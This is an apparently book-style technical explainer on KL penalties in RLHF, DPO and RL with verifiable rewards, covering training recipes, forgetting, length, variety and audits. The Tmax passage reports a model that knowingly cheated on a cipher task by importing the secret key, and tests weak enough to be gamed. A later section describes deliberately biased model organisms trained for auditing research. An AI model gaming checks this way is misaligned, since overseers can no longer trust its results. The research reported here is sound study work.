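Some versions of DPO with "constrained" in their names limit something other than KL divergence. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) maximizes reward minus a KL penalty while keeping the expected harmfulness score of a response at or below zero. The Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on harmfulness, while the KL coefficient β stays fixed throughout.

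Their method first runs ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second model on harmfulness comparisons, using the first model's implicit rewards in place of a reward model and adjusting the multiplier between rounds. This requires training two models, while several earlier methods needed three: a reward model, a cost model and the final policy.

Meeting a safety constraint can move the policy closer to the reference or further from it. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimum without a safety constraint is 0.26 nats from the reference. Suppose the policy must give a safe response at least half the time. If A is the only safe response, the constrained optimum is 0.05 nats from the reference, because A was already common. If C is the only safe response, it is 0.57 nats away. A developer who wants to limit both harm and drift therefore needs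 two constraints.

### The cost of sampling

Measuring reverse KL requires generating responses during training, which brings back part of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid. A DPO update can process a stored response in one pass because all of its tokens are known in advance. Generating a 500-token response takes about 500 sequential steps, and HyPO has to generate responses at every update.

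A developer could measure the KL only every few hundred updates, for example, and still have time to adjust λ or β, or stop the run, before the policy moved much further. The first measurements need to be closer together to catch early drift.

With KL control added this way, DPO is still simpler than PPO because it needs no reward model or value network. A developer may want some of the sampled responses labelled, since a low KL on them is not evidence that people would like them.

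## Do developers still use the KL penalty?

The KL penalty is optional in PPO and related methods, and several prominent recipes from 2025 and 2026 set its coefficient to zero. Whether developers keep the penalty depends largely on where the rewards come from. Most still use it with a learned reward model, but many leave it out when a program can check the answer.

### Settings before the change

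In InstructGPT, the KL penalty wasn't enough to preserve everything the original model could do. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI added the loss term for ordinary pretraining text because performance had dropped on public language benchmarks. Extra terms like this often disappear in the next generation of models, he writes, while the KL penalty has lasted. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include it.

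By 2024, 0.05 was a common coefficient in academic work. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a competing method, lists a KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO and a β of 0.05 for DPO in its experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. Both used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and DPO trained for one epoch. The equal coefficients don't imply that PPO and DPO moved the model equally far. For iterative DPO, the paper lists both a β and a separate KL coefficient, each 0.05.

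The adaptive controller, which steers β towards a target KL, has largely disappeared. Lambert cites library code as evidence in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from his post-training course. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, still had a controller in version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. The open-instruct library uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05. A developer who uses these tools unmodified sets the strength of the KL penalty and then finds out what KL results, much as a DPO user does, but can at least see the KL during the run.

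### Recipes without a penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on code the model wrote. The policy still learns from its own responses, so the developer could penalize KL as before.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. Its algorithm builds on GRPO and IcePop, a technique whose original version included a KL term. The developers removed that term "to accelerate RL improvement". Their loss still has a setting named β, equal to 2, but it controls the width of a filter described below, not a KL penalty.

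According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models go further, with neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy in the recipes from K2 to K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3* (2026) one with 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, a frozen copy of K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, so doing without a reference policy also saves a lot of hardware.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of a developer trying the penalty and rejecting it. The team trained small open models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with tests to check the result. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of such tasks. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their code extends open-instruct, which already had a working penalty.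 Lambert co-wrote the paper, so his lecture is a first-hand account of this decision.

Runs still collapsed with β set to zero, often after about 300 steps in the developers' early experiments. To keep a late collapse from ruining the result, the developers evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one that scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark of the same kind. This resembles the early stopping that worked as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments, except that here the developers had a trustworthy score for choosing the checkpoint.

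### Rewards that are harder to exploit

A learned reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts, but a program that checks whether an answer equals 42 stays just as accurate. Lambert gives this difference as the main reason developers now rely less on the KL penalty.

The argument depends on good checks, and automatic checks can be surprisingly bad. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model review their first 14,601 terminal tasks, it judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% leaked the answer into the environment where the policy would work. They repaired most of these tasks and dropped the rest. A policy trained on the unrepaired tasks could have earned full reward without solving them. A KL penalty would have been a poor defence, because copying a leaked answer may require very little KL divergence.

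Even the finished model sometimes cheated. On one cipher-breaking benchmark task, it imported the secret key from the program's own code, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the result anyway. It scored zero. So "verifiable" means only that a program assigns the reward, and the developer still has to find out what the program will accept.

### How much does a penalty slow learning?

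In principle, a policy needs little KL to learn to answer correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference solves a problem with probability p. The nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the reference's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

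If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, raising that to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty for that divergence would be 0.23, far less than the 0.99 gained in expected reward. Even if the reference solved the problem only once in a million attempts, the penalty would be only 0.69.

In practice, training moves the policy further from the reference model than success requires, because it also changes how the model words its reasoning, how long it thinks and how it formats its work. Suppose an answer has 20,000 tokens and the policy has drifted by an average of 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 200 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 10, ten times the largest possible reward, so the original policy would score higher even if it failed every problem. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.2. A coefficient that suited short summaries can therefore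 stop a reasoning model from learning.

Some training code averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it. In this example, averaging would reduce the penalty at β = 0.05 to 0.0005, which is almost nothing. Published coefficients are hard to compare without knowing whether the penalty was summed or averaged, the scale of the rewards, and the length of the responses.

### When two copies of the model disagree

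The third reason for the change is that large training systems usually keep two copies of the policy, which give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. One copy writes the responses in software built for fast text generation, and the other computes the gradients in the training software. The probabilities differ because the two programs do the arithmetic in different ways.

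The sampling copy can also lag behind the training copy. To keep the hardware busy, developers often let the sampling copy continue writing while the training copy updates, so some responses come from weights several updates old. The training data then comes partly from a slightly different model, although the update is meant to use responses from the current policy.

These errors matter more in long tasks. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls per attempt. Suppose the two copies' log-probabilities differed at each token by an independent random amount of about 0.01 nats. Over a full-length attempt, the differences would typically add up to about 2.6 nats, so the copies' probabilities for the whole attempt would differ by a factor of about 13. In Ivison and colleagues' pilot experiments, instability did not appear with fewer than 5 assistant turns and grew after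 10.

Much of the remedy is careful engineering. Ivison and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which greatly reduced the largest disagreements for Qwen 3.5 models. The GLM-5 developers traced one problem to the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. Their fast selection routine could give different results on identical inputs, and performance fell drastically after a few training steps. They fixed this by using a slower routine that always gave the same result for the same input.

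A KL penalty to the reference doesn't measure this disagreement. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the KL between them is zero, but the sampling and training copies of the policy may already disagree. A policy can also be hundreds of nats from the reference while its two copies agree almost perfectly.

### Limits relative to the sampling policy

IcePop deals with disagreement token by token. In the version in *GLM-5*, the code divides the probability that the training copy gave a sampled token by the probability that the sampling copy gave it:

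$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token's update is weighted by ρ if ρ lies between ½ and 2; otherwise the token contributes nothing. The usual PPO clipping still applies, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

For long agent tasks, where the sampling copy's weights may change mid-response, the GLM-5 developers use a simpler rule. They divide each token's probability under the current training policy by the probability recorded when it was sampled. This single ratio reflects both numerical disagreement between the two copies and the age of the sampling weights. Tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range contribute nothing to the update. The developers also discard a whole response if the oldest weights used to generate it are too far behind the current ones.

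DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which Ivison and colleagues used, is based on the difference between the sampled token's two probabilities instead of their ratio. This difference approximates the total variation distance, which is how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The difference equals the distance if all other tokens are counted as a single outcome. Ivison and colleagues limited the difference to 0.1.

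The two tests can disagree about the same token.

| Probability when sampled | Probability in the training copy | Ratio | Difference | Inside GLM-5's IcePop band? | Inside the DPPO limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.003 | No | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.20 | Yes | No |

The second row illustrates the argument for DPPO. A rare token can have a large ratio even when its probability has barely changed in absolute terms, so a rule based on ratios discards a harmless update. Lambert describes the ratio as a noisy one-sample estimate of the divergence that DPPO tries to measure more directly. In the TMax experiments, GRPO collapsed more severely than DPPO, though larger groups of responses per prompt also helped.

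None of these rules is a KL budget. Like PPO's clipping, they compare the policy with the sampling copy, and developers regularly replace that copy's weights with the latest ones. If a token started at a probability of 0.1% under the reference and gained 10 percentage points between one replacement and the next, it would stay within the DPPO limit each time and reach 90% after nine replacements. If the other tokens kept their relative proportions, the policy would then be about 5.9 nats from the reference at that one position.

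A KL penalty can have the same moving reference. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline for models trained from scratch penalizes KL from the policy that generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end, and its error rose during training. That result supports staying close to the sampling policy when a batch is used for several updates. These experiments had no KL budget relative to a starting model, so they aren't evidence about one, though a reader who sees only "reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.04" could easily think they are.

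### Runs that fail without it, and runs that fail anyway

Some recent work does find that training needs a penalty relative to the reference. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales this kind of RL up to a trillion parameters, reports that training remained stable with the penalty. Without it, the gap between the training and sampling copies of the model kept growing, the policy's outputs lost their variety, and the reward eventually crashed. The paper also compares methods for handling this gap. IcePop delayed a collapse but failed at around step 2,700, while the paper's own method remained stable.

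This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that developers can replace the penalty with limits on mismatch. It also suggests that the two kinds of drift are connected. *Ring-Zero* notes that algorithms which strongly amplify unlikely tokens learn faster but are less stable. Small numerical differences also produce large ratios on unlikely tokens. A penalty that discourages the policy from favouring responses the reference would rarely write may therefore keep the two copies in closer agreement, even though it never compares them. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the growing gap in the runs without a penalty.

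Other experiments found less benefit. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with the sampling copy lagging well behind the copy being trained. Subtracting a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 from the reward didn't prevent the eventual collapse, and it lowered the run's best accuracy. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), adding a KL term made no noticeable difference to the success rate during training.

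*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being certain of their own answers. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the paper's wider tests, which included a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty delayed collapse but did not prevent it. We should expect this, since a model can always become more certain without becoming more correct, and the reward still favours doing so when a penalty is added.

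These results come from different models, rewards and coefficients, so they don't support a general conclusion. They would make sense if the value of a penalty depends on what is going wrong. For instance, staying near the reference doesn't correct for old samples, but it can help when the policy is drifting towards responses that neither copy handles well. Small coefficients are also weak tests of the penalty. A run that was unstable at 0.001 might have been stable at 0.01, though it would probably have learned more slowly.

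Tool use also makes an average KL harder to interpret. A developer blog post from Microsoft (2026) describes an instability that begins when tool results put the model in situations the reference would rarely encounter. It can build up over a long task without showing in the overall KL, reward or entropy. For example, 50 tokens written after a strange error message might each be 2 nats from the reference. Over a 20,000-token attempt, those 100 nats would add only 0.005 nats to the average per token. To catch this, a developer would have to log the KL separately for tokens that follow tool results.

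### KL as a repair after training

GLM-5's developers dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training but brought reverse KL back in the final stage, distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints. The earlier stages are supervised fine-tuning, RL for reasoning, RL for agent tasks and general RL, in that order. The developers added distillation because training for one goal after another can erode skills the model already had.

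During distillation, the model writes responses to prompts from an earlier stage, and the checkpoint from that stage acts as teacher. The loss is the one from reasoning RL, but with a different advantage for each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

Averaged over tokens the current policy samples, this is the negative of the reverse KL from the teacher at that position. Raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage therefore moves the policy towards the teacher, apart from the effects of clipping and small differences between the two copies. The log-ratio is the same as in the classical penalty with the sign reversed, but there is no task reward to weigh it against. There is also more than one teacher, so the model doesn't simply return to where it started.

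The developers let the policy drift during RL and afterwards use KL to pull it back towards checkpoints they know to be good at particular things, rather than using KL as a budget. They can choose which drift to undo, which isn't possible with a single penalty towards one reference. But the approach offers no protection while RL is running, and it requires checkpoints worth returning to.

The general RL stage matters most for preference training, and its KL settings are the least clear. It covers qualities such as empathy and writing style, which no program can check, so the rewards come partly from learned models. *GLM-5* describes one type, the outcome reward model, as susceptible to reward hacking. The developers combine it with fixed rules and with language models that write out their evaluations, and they use human-written responses as examples of good style. *GLM-5* gives no KL coefficient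 for this stage and doesn't mention removing the penalty. The removal it does report applies to reasoning, so the paper doesn't show that developers no longer need a penalty with learned rewards.

### Where DPO fits

GLM-5's training stages don't include DPO, and Ivison and colleagues didn't use it either. They started RL directly from released Qwen 3.5 models, but fine-tuned the older Qwen 3 8B on demonstrations before RL. When a program can grade any new answer, there is little reason to turn its grades into stored preference pairs, because the model can learn from fresh responses instead.

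DPO works better when the developer has human comparisons but no reliable way to score new responses. The developer can run DPO after supervised fine-tuning, then use RL on tasks with checkable answers. A KL penalty during RL would usually measure distance from the model DPO produced, so even a tight penalty wouldn't undo any drift DPO had already caused. We also can't infer from two recipes without DPO how common DPO is elsewhere.

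A developer who sets β to zero in GRPO can still log the KL during training, as in the OLMo run that Lambert presents, and turn the penalty on partway through if the policy starts to degenerate. DPO doesn't provide this control. Developers who remove the reference model from memory, as Kimi's reportedly do, can no longer measure the KL during training, but they can restore the measurement by loading a saved copy of the starting model.

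### What outsiders can find out

Ivison and colleagues published their code, data, checkpoints and a full list of settings, including β = 0. Since their starting models are also public, anyone with enough hardware can generate responses from a trained model and estimate its KL divergence from its starting model, which is more informative than β alone.

The published details of GLM-5's reasoning training include the loss, the clipping limits and the number of responses per prompt. They describe how each update works but not how far the model ended up from its supervised version. To measure that distance, an outsider would need the checkpoint from before RL as well as the final weights.

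Developers of closed models disclose far less. Ivison and colleagues' comparison table has a question mark for every closed model's parameter count. A user who can only send prompts and read the replies has no reference model to compare against and usually can't get the full token probabilities. The open recipes are a poor basis for guessing how closed models were trained, since the developers who publish them may differ from closed laboratories in their data, their rewards and how much instability they can tolerate. Only a closed model's developer knows whether its training included a KL penalty, a limit on the sampler, DPO or some mixture of them.

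## What does the choice change in a deployed model?

Deployed models trained with PPO and DPO can behave differently, but the KL penalty isn't necessarily the reason, because PPO also trains on responses the model generates during training and scores them with a separate reward model. Measuring the penalty's effect requires changing only the penalty, and most comparisons change several things at once.

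### Response quality at equal KL

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compares online and offline training at equal distances from the starting model. Both versions used the IPO loss, so neither is exactly PPO or DPO. The offline version trained on stored pairs of responses, while the online version sampled pairs from the current policy and used a proxy preference model to choose the better response in each.

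An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline policy trained on these labels directly, while the online version used them to train its 770-million-parameter proxy. The online version therefore had no more information about the simulated preferences than the offline policy did.

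The win rates of both the online and offline versions rose and then fell as the KL grew. At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, coefficients and run lengths for the offline version but only one setting for the online version, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

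The gap remains at equal KL, so a difference in total drift can't explain it. Even with a perfect KL controller, DPO might therefore perform worse than an online method. But the experiment measures the value of fresh samples and provides little evidence about the value of a penalty.

One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little on three of the datasets, but on the chatbot comparisons the new policy came close to the online one. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. Pairs seem to help most when they resemble what the policy is writing at the time.

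Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When the final online policies generated the stored pairs, offline training improved only slightly on the supervised model. It worked better with pairs from a source close to the starting policy, which are roughly the data an online method uses in its first steps.

When used as classifiers, the offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the stored pairs. The online policies stayed near or below 50%, yet they wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues used small models and a model as the judge, but the gap in response quality persisted when they made the policies larger.

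*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares the two methods directly. It gives an example with three possible responses, one of which the reference model never produces. A policy that produces this response 90% of the time can still minimize the DPO loss, while PPO always produces the first of the three. Like the far policy in the earlier example, this shows what the DPO loss permits, but it doesn't measure how much quality a real DPO model loses.

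The HyPO experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the KL penalty, because Song and colleagues added a KL term to DPO without adding any labels. However, they didn't compare win rates at equal KL.

### Keeping earlier skills

Training on a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Preventing this is a common reason to keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model. Recent experiments suggest that on-policy training prevents much of this forgetting even without a KL penalty.

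In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, with answers from stronger models for mathematics and chemistry. The others used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. They then tested every model on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for coding, general knowledge and instruction following. For similar gains on the new tasks, the GRPO models lost almost nothing on these benchmarks, while the supervised models lost a lot, most of all after mathematics training.

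The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have protected the earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the protection comes from sampling. On-policy training reinforces correct answers that the model already gives, whereas supervised training can move the model towards answers it would rarely have written.

Suppose that in the three-response example, B and C are both correct and A is wrong. Keeping only the correct samples produces a policy that gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, the same ratio as under the reference. This policy is 0.69 nats from the reference. Supervised training on demonstrations that all give C produces a policy 2.30 nats away. Both policies are always correct, but the second has changed far more than the task required. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the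 lowest KL. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so for language models it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

They also report that KL on the new task predicts forgetting with an R² of 0.96, which Lambert repeats in his lecture. That figure comes from a small network that learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even while the researchers measured how well it still recognized clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71, so KL left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained, some of which is probably measurement noise.

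These figures use forward KL, while PPO's penalty uses reverse KL, so a developer can't apply a limit in nats from one to the other. In the digit experiment, reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well as forward KL, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed did much worse, at 0.34 to 0.58.

To test whether a smaller KL prevents forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the digit network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. What the model learns to produce therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

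The most relevant test for DPO used SimPO, which has no reference model. On the chemistry task, SimPO trained on stored pairs of correct and incorrect answers and caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. An on-policy method that trained only on correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. So fresh sampling, rather than training on wrong answers, protected earlier skills. DPO might cause less forgetting than SimPO, especially with pairs sampled from the starting model, but the experiment didn't include DPO.

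Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the KL penalty itself by running GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and again with zero, on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown. Except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, the models gained about as much on the new task and lost about as little elsewhere without the penalty as with it. This is a fairly clean test, and it suggests that the penalty adds little to what on-policy training already preserves. However, a program could check every answer, so the result may not carry over to a learned reward model that the policy can exploit.

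The difference between supervised training and GRPO was much larger. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
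| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The other tasks included two safety tests, so some of what the supervised models lost could matter a great deal after release.

This is the opposite of what the two directions of KL might suggest. Supervised training minimizes forward KL from its data, which penalizes a model for leaving out anything in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to its optimal policy, which lets a model leave things out. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves. When the model had a single peak that had to move to learn the new task, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old distribution than forward KL. When the model had one peak for old knowledge and another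 for the new task, reverse KL moved the second peak and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL stretched the second peak and took probability from the first. A language model has many skills, so the second case is probably the better comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. This caused more forgetting than GRPO for similar gains, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most or all of the forgetting. If the same holds for preference pairs, iterative DPO should cause less forgetting than a single run on stored pairs, even without a KL term.

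The two papers disagree about how reliably KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold in their experiments. A developer can reasonably treat a high KL as a reason to test the model's earlier skills, but a low KL is a poor reason to skip those tests.

### Adding a KL anchor to supervised training

DPO also seems to preserve more of the original model than supervised training does in some settings, and its reference model may be why. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested this idea in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. Their model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, to check whether auditing tools find it.

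Researchers used either DPO or supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions with a bias. One bias was towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. The researchers kept only models that showed the bias reliably when the patient had the relevant characteristic and mostly avoided it otherwise. Among these, the DPO models retained 88% to 99% of the original model's accuracy on other medical questions, while the supervised models retained 74% to 89%.

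The researchers then added a reverse-KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to supervised training. If DPO's advantage came from being anchored to the original model, the penalty should have closed much of the gap. On a scale where the original model's medical accuracy is 100, the penalty changed the average by +1.5, +0.2 and −0.9 points for the three biases, while DPO's advantage in the same comparison was 9 to 12 points. The penalty helped some runs learn the bias, but it didn't measurably improve how much medical accuracy they retained.

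This is useful evidence against a simple explanation, but weak evidence that KL makes no difference. Each average came from only one to six successful runs. For age bias, the 95% interval around the penalized average was about ±23 points, wide enough to include a benefit as large as DPO's. The training responses contained only an answer choice, so the penalty had few tokens to act on. The experiment also used only one penalty coefficient.

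For the gender bias, the DPO runs also used learning rates ten times lower than the supervised runs did, which would reduce drift by itself. Their loss included a supervised term that directly raised the probability of the preferred response. Without it, DPO mostly failed to teach the age and race biases. On the race bias, 70% of responses contained no answer the researchers could read, and at higher learning rates some models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. The DPO loss still contained the reference in these runs, with β at 0.05. So we can't tell from this comparison whether DPO's reference, its lower learning rate or its contrast between two answers preserved the medical knowledge.

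### Longer and less varied responses

Models often learn to write longer responses because people and reward models tend to prefer them. Lamparth and colleagues list this among the recurring side effects of both RLHF and DPO. In principle, PPO's KL penalty discourages longer responses somewhat when the code sums it over tokens, because extra tokens add to the penalty wherever the policy differs from the reference model. DPO applies no such penalty to the responses the policy generates.

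But a response can get much longer at very little KL. Suppose the reference has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence, so its responses average five sentences. A policy with a 10% chance would average ten. If it otherwise writes as the reference would, the KL at each sentence ending is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.037$$

Over ten sentences this adds up to about 0.37 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for doubling the average length would be only 0.018 in reward, so even a small preference for longer answers would outweigh it. Keeping the KL small doesn't prevent this. In the DPO sweeps by Rafailov and colleagues, length predicted the implicit reward more strongly when the KL was small.

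A direct length penalty works better, but its side effects need monitoring. The penalty that Lamparth and colleagues added, described in an earlier section, shortened responses but also made the model overconfident.

Loss of variety is a similar problem. Lambert describes reverse KL as "mode-seeking", and a policy can lose a lot of variety while its reverse KL stays small. Suppose the reference model uses 100 plots equally often when asked for a story. A policy that uses only ten of them, also equally often, has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats, which is small for a long story, although its forward KL is infinite.

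Slight preferences among people can also become strong tendencies in the model. Suppose the reference model uses two writing styles equally often, and people prefer the first 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first style has a reward 0.1 higher. The best policy would use it 52.5% of the time at β = 1, but 88% of the time at β = 0.05, with a KL of only 0.33 nats.

Ideal DPO training with the same β would give the same result, since the two methods share an objective. Removing the penalty from PPO would reduce variety further, because the reward would then favour the first style every time. The *Ring-Zero* experiments, where outputs lost their variety without a penalty, fit this pattern. The penalty therefore preserves some variety, but a developer who cares about variety should measure it directly, for instance by sampling many responses to the same open-ended prompt.

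### Cost and repeatability

PPO-based RLHF and DPO need quite different resources during training, but both produce a single network of the same size, so generating a token takes the same compute with either. One model takes more compute to run than the other only if its responses are longer.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Policy, value network, reward model, reference | Policy and reference |
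| Weights for 7-billion-parameter models, 2 bytes per parameter | 56 GB | 28 GB |
| Text generated during training | New responses for every batch | None |
| If the KL gets too high | Raise β or stop the run | Use an earlier checkpoint or train again |

The memory figures assume that all the networks are the same size, and they leave out gradients and optimizer state, which take up much more. A DPO developer can save another 14 GB by computing the reference's probabilities for the stored pairs before training and then removing the reference from memory. PPO can't do this because it generates its responses during training.

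Sampling accounts for much of the difference in computation. In each round of the GRPO runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 8 prompts, or 512 in total. Supervised training on the same tasks used one stored answer per prompt.

Tang and colleagues compare quality at matched KL, without matching computation. With the same hardware, a developer using DPO could try several values of β, or use the money saved on computation to collect more preference labels. Online methods also need tuning. Tang and colleagues used a single online setting, based partly on earlier work that involved extensive tuning on summarization. A developer with a new kind of data might have to repeat that tuning, with sampling in each attempt.

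Repeatability is one of the better arguments for controlling the KL during PPO. Lambert notes that a controller brings runs with different seeds to the same KL budget. This makes experiments easier to compare, but the models can still behave differently, because many different policies can have the same KL.

DPO doesn't adjust itself in this way, but its KL can be fairly consistent when only the seed changes, as it was in the HyPO comparison. The controller is more useful when the reward model, the data or the starting model changes, because a fixed β can then move the model quite a different distance. With either method, it's safer to train with more than one seed and test each model. In their medical experiments, Wang and colleagues ran DPO 36 times on the age bias, with three seeds for each of several settings, and only 8 runs met their standard.

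### Cautious and bolder releases

A developer with a model already in use may want the next version to behave similarly, especially if other companies have built products around the current one. For a new product, a larger change may be worth the risk. The developer can use KL as a rough measure of how large the change is.

With either method, the developer can release an early checkpoint, which is usually closer to the reference, and keep a later one for further testing.

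After training, Wang and colleagues moved their DPO models part of the way back towards the original model by merging the weights. With LoRA, multiplying the added weights by a fraction has the same effect, so no new training is needed. For one model with the age bias, keeping 80% of the change left the biased behaviour as frequent as before. Moving further back raised medical accuracy from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's, but keeping 60% or less of the change brought the bias below the researchers' threshold.

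The behaviour they wanted to keep here was a deliberate flaw, but a developer could use the same method to keep an improvement. The useful fraction will differ between models. For the race and gender biases, the DPO models had lost little, so merging didn't help much.

A release that stays closer to the current model isn't always safer. If the current model complies with dangerous requests, a version close to it probably will too, and training it to refuse may require a large KL on those prompts. A developer might therefore want a small KL on ordinary requests and a large one where the old behaviour was wrong, which a single KL average can't specify.

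### KL as evidence in an audit

An auditor with access to both models can learn something definite from a KL figure. Suppose the reference shows some behaviour in a share p of its responses to a prompt, and the trained policy shows it in a share q. Sorting all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't can't increase the KL, so

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

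The KL on a prompt therefore limits how often the fine-tuned model can show a behaviour on that prompt. The limits below are for a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses.

| KL on the prompt, in nats | Highest possible rate under the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

A KL of 0.01 nats is a strong assurance for most purposes, although even that allows the behaviour to become about 1,600 times as common. A KL of 10 nats gives almost no information about whether the model is safe on that prompt.

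An average KL over prompts limits the KL on any one prompt much less. If the average is 0.01 nats, one in a thousand prompts could have a KL of 10 nats, provided the policy were unchanged on the rest. The last row of the table would then apply to those prompts. An auditor who sees only the average can't rule this out.

The auditor may also miss the group entirely. Tang and colleagues estimated KL from 256 prompts, which is reasonable for comparing training methods. But a random sample of that size has a 77% chance of containing no prompt from a group that makes up one in a thousand prompts. The auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

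A serious change can go unnoticed in general results, as the medical models show. The original model chose the rheumatoid arthritis answer in about 4% of the test questions about female patients, while the successful DPO models chose it in at least 75%. Yet the DPO models averaged 98% of the original's score across a set of measures that included general knowledge, chat quality and medical accuracy. An average KL over ordinary prompts could hide the change too.

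It's therefore better to choose groups of important prompts deliberately and report the KL for each group. The groups might include dangerous requests, questions about medical doses, and questions that differ only in the patient's sex or race. The spread within each group matters too, since a few prompts can account for most of an average.

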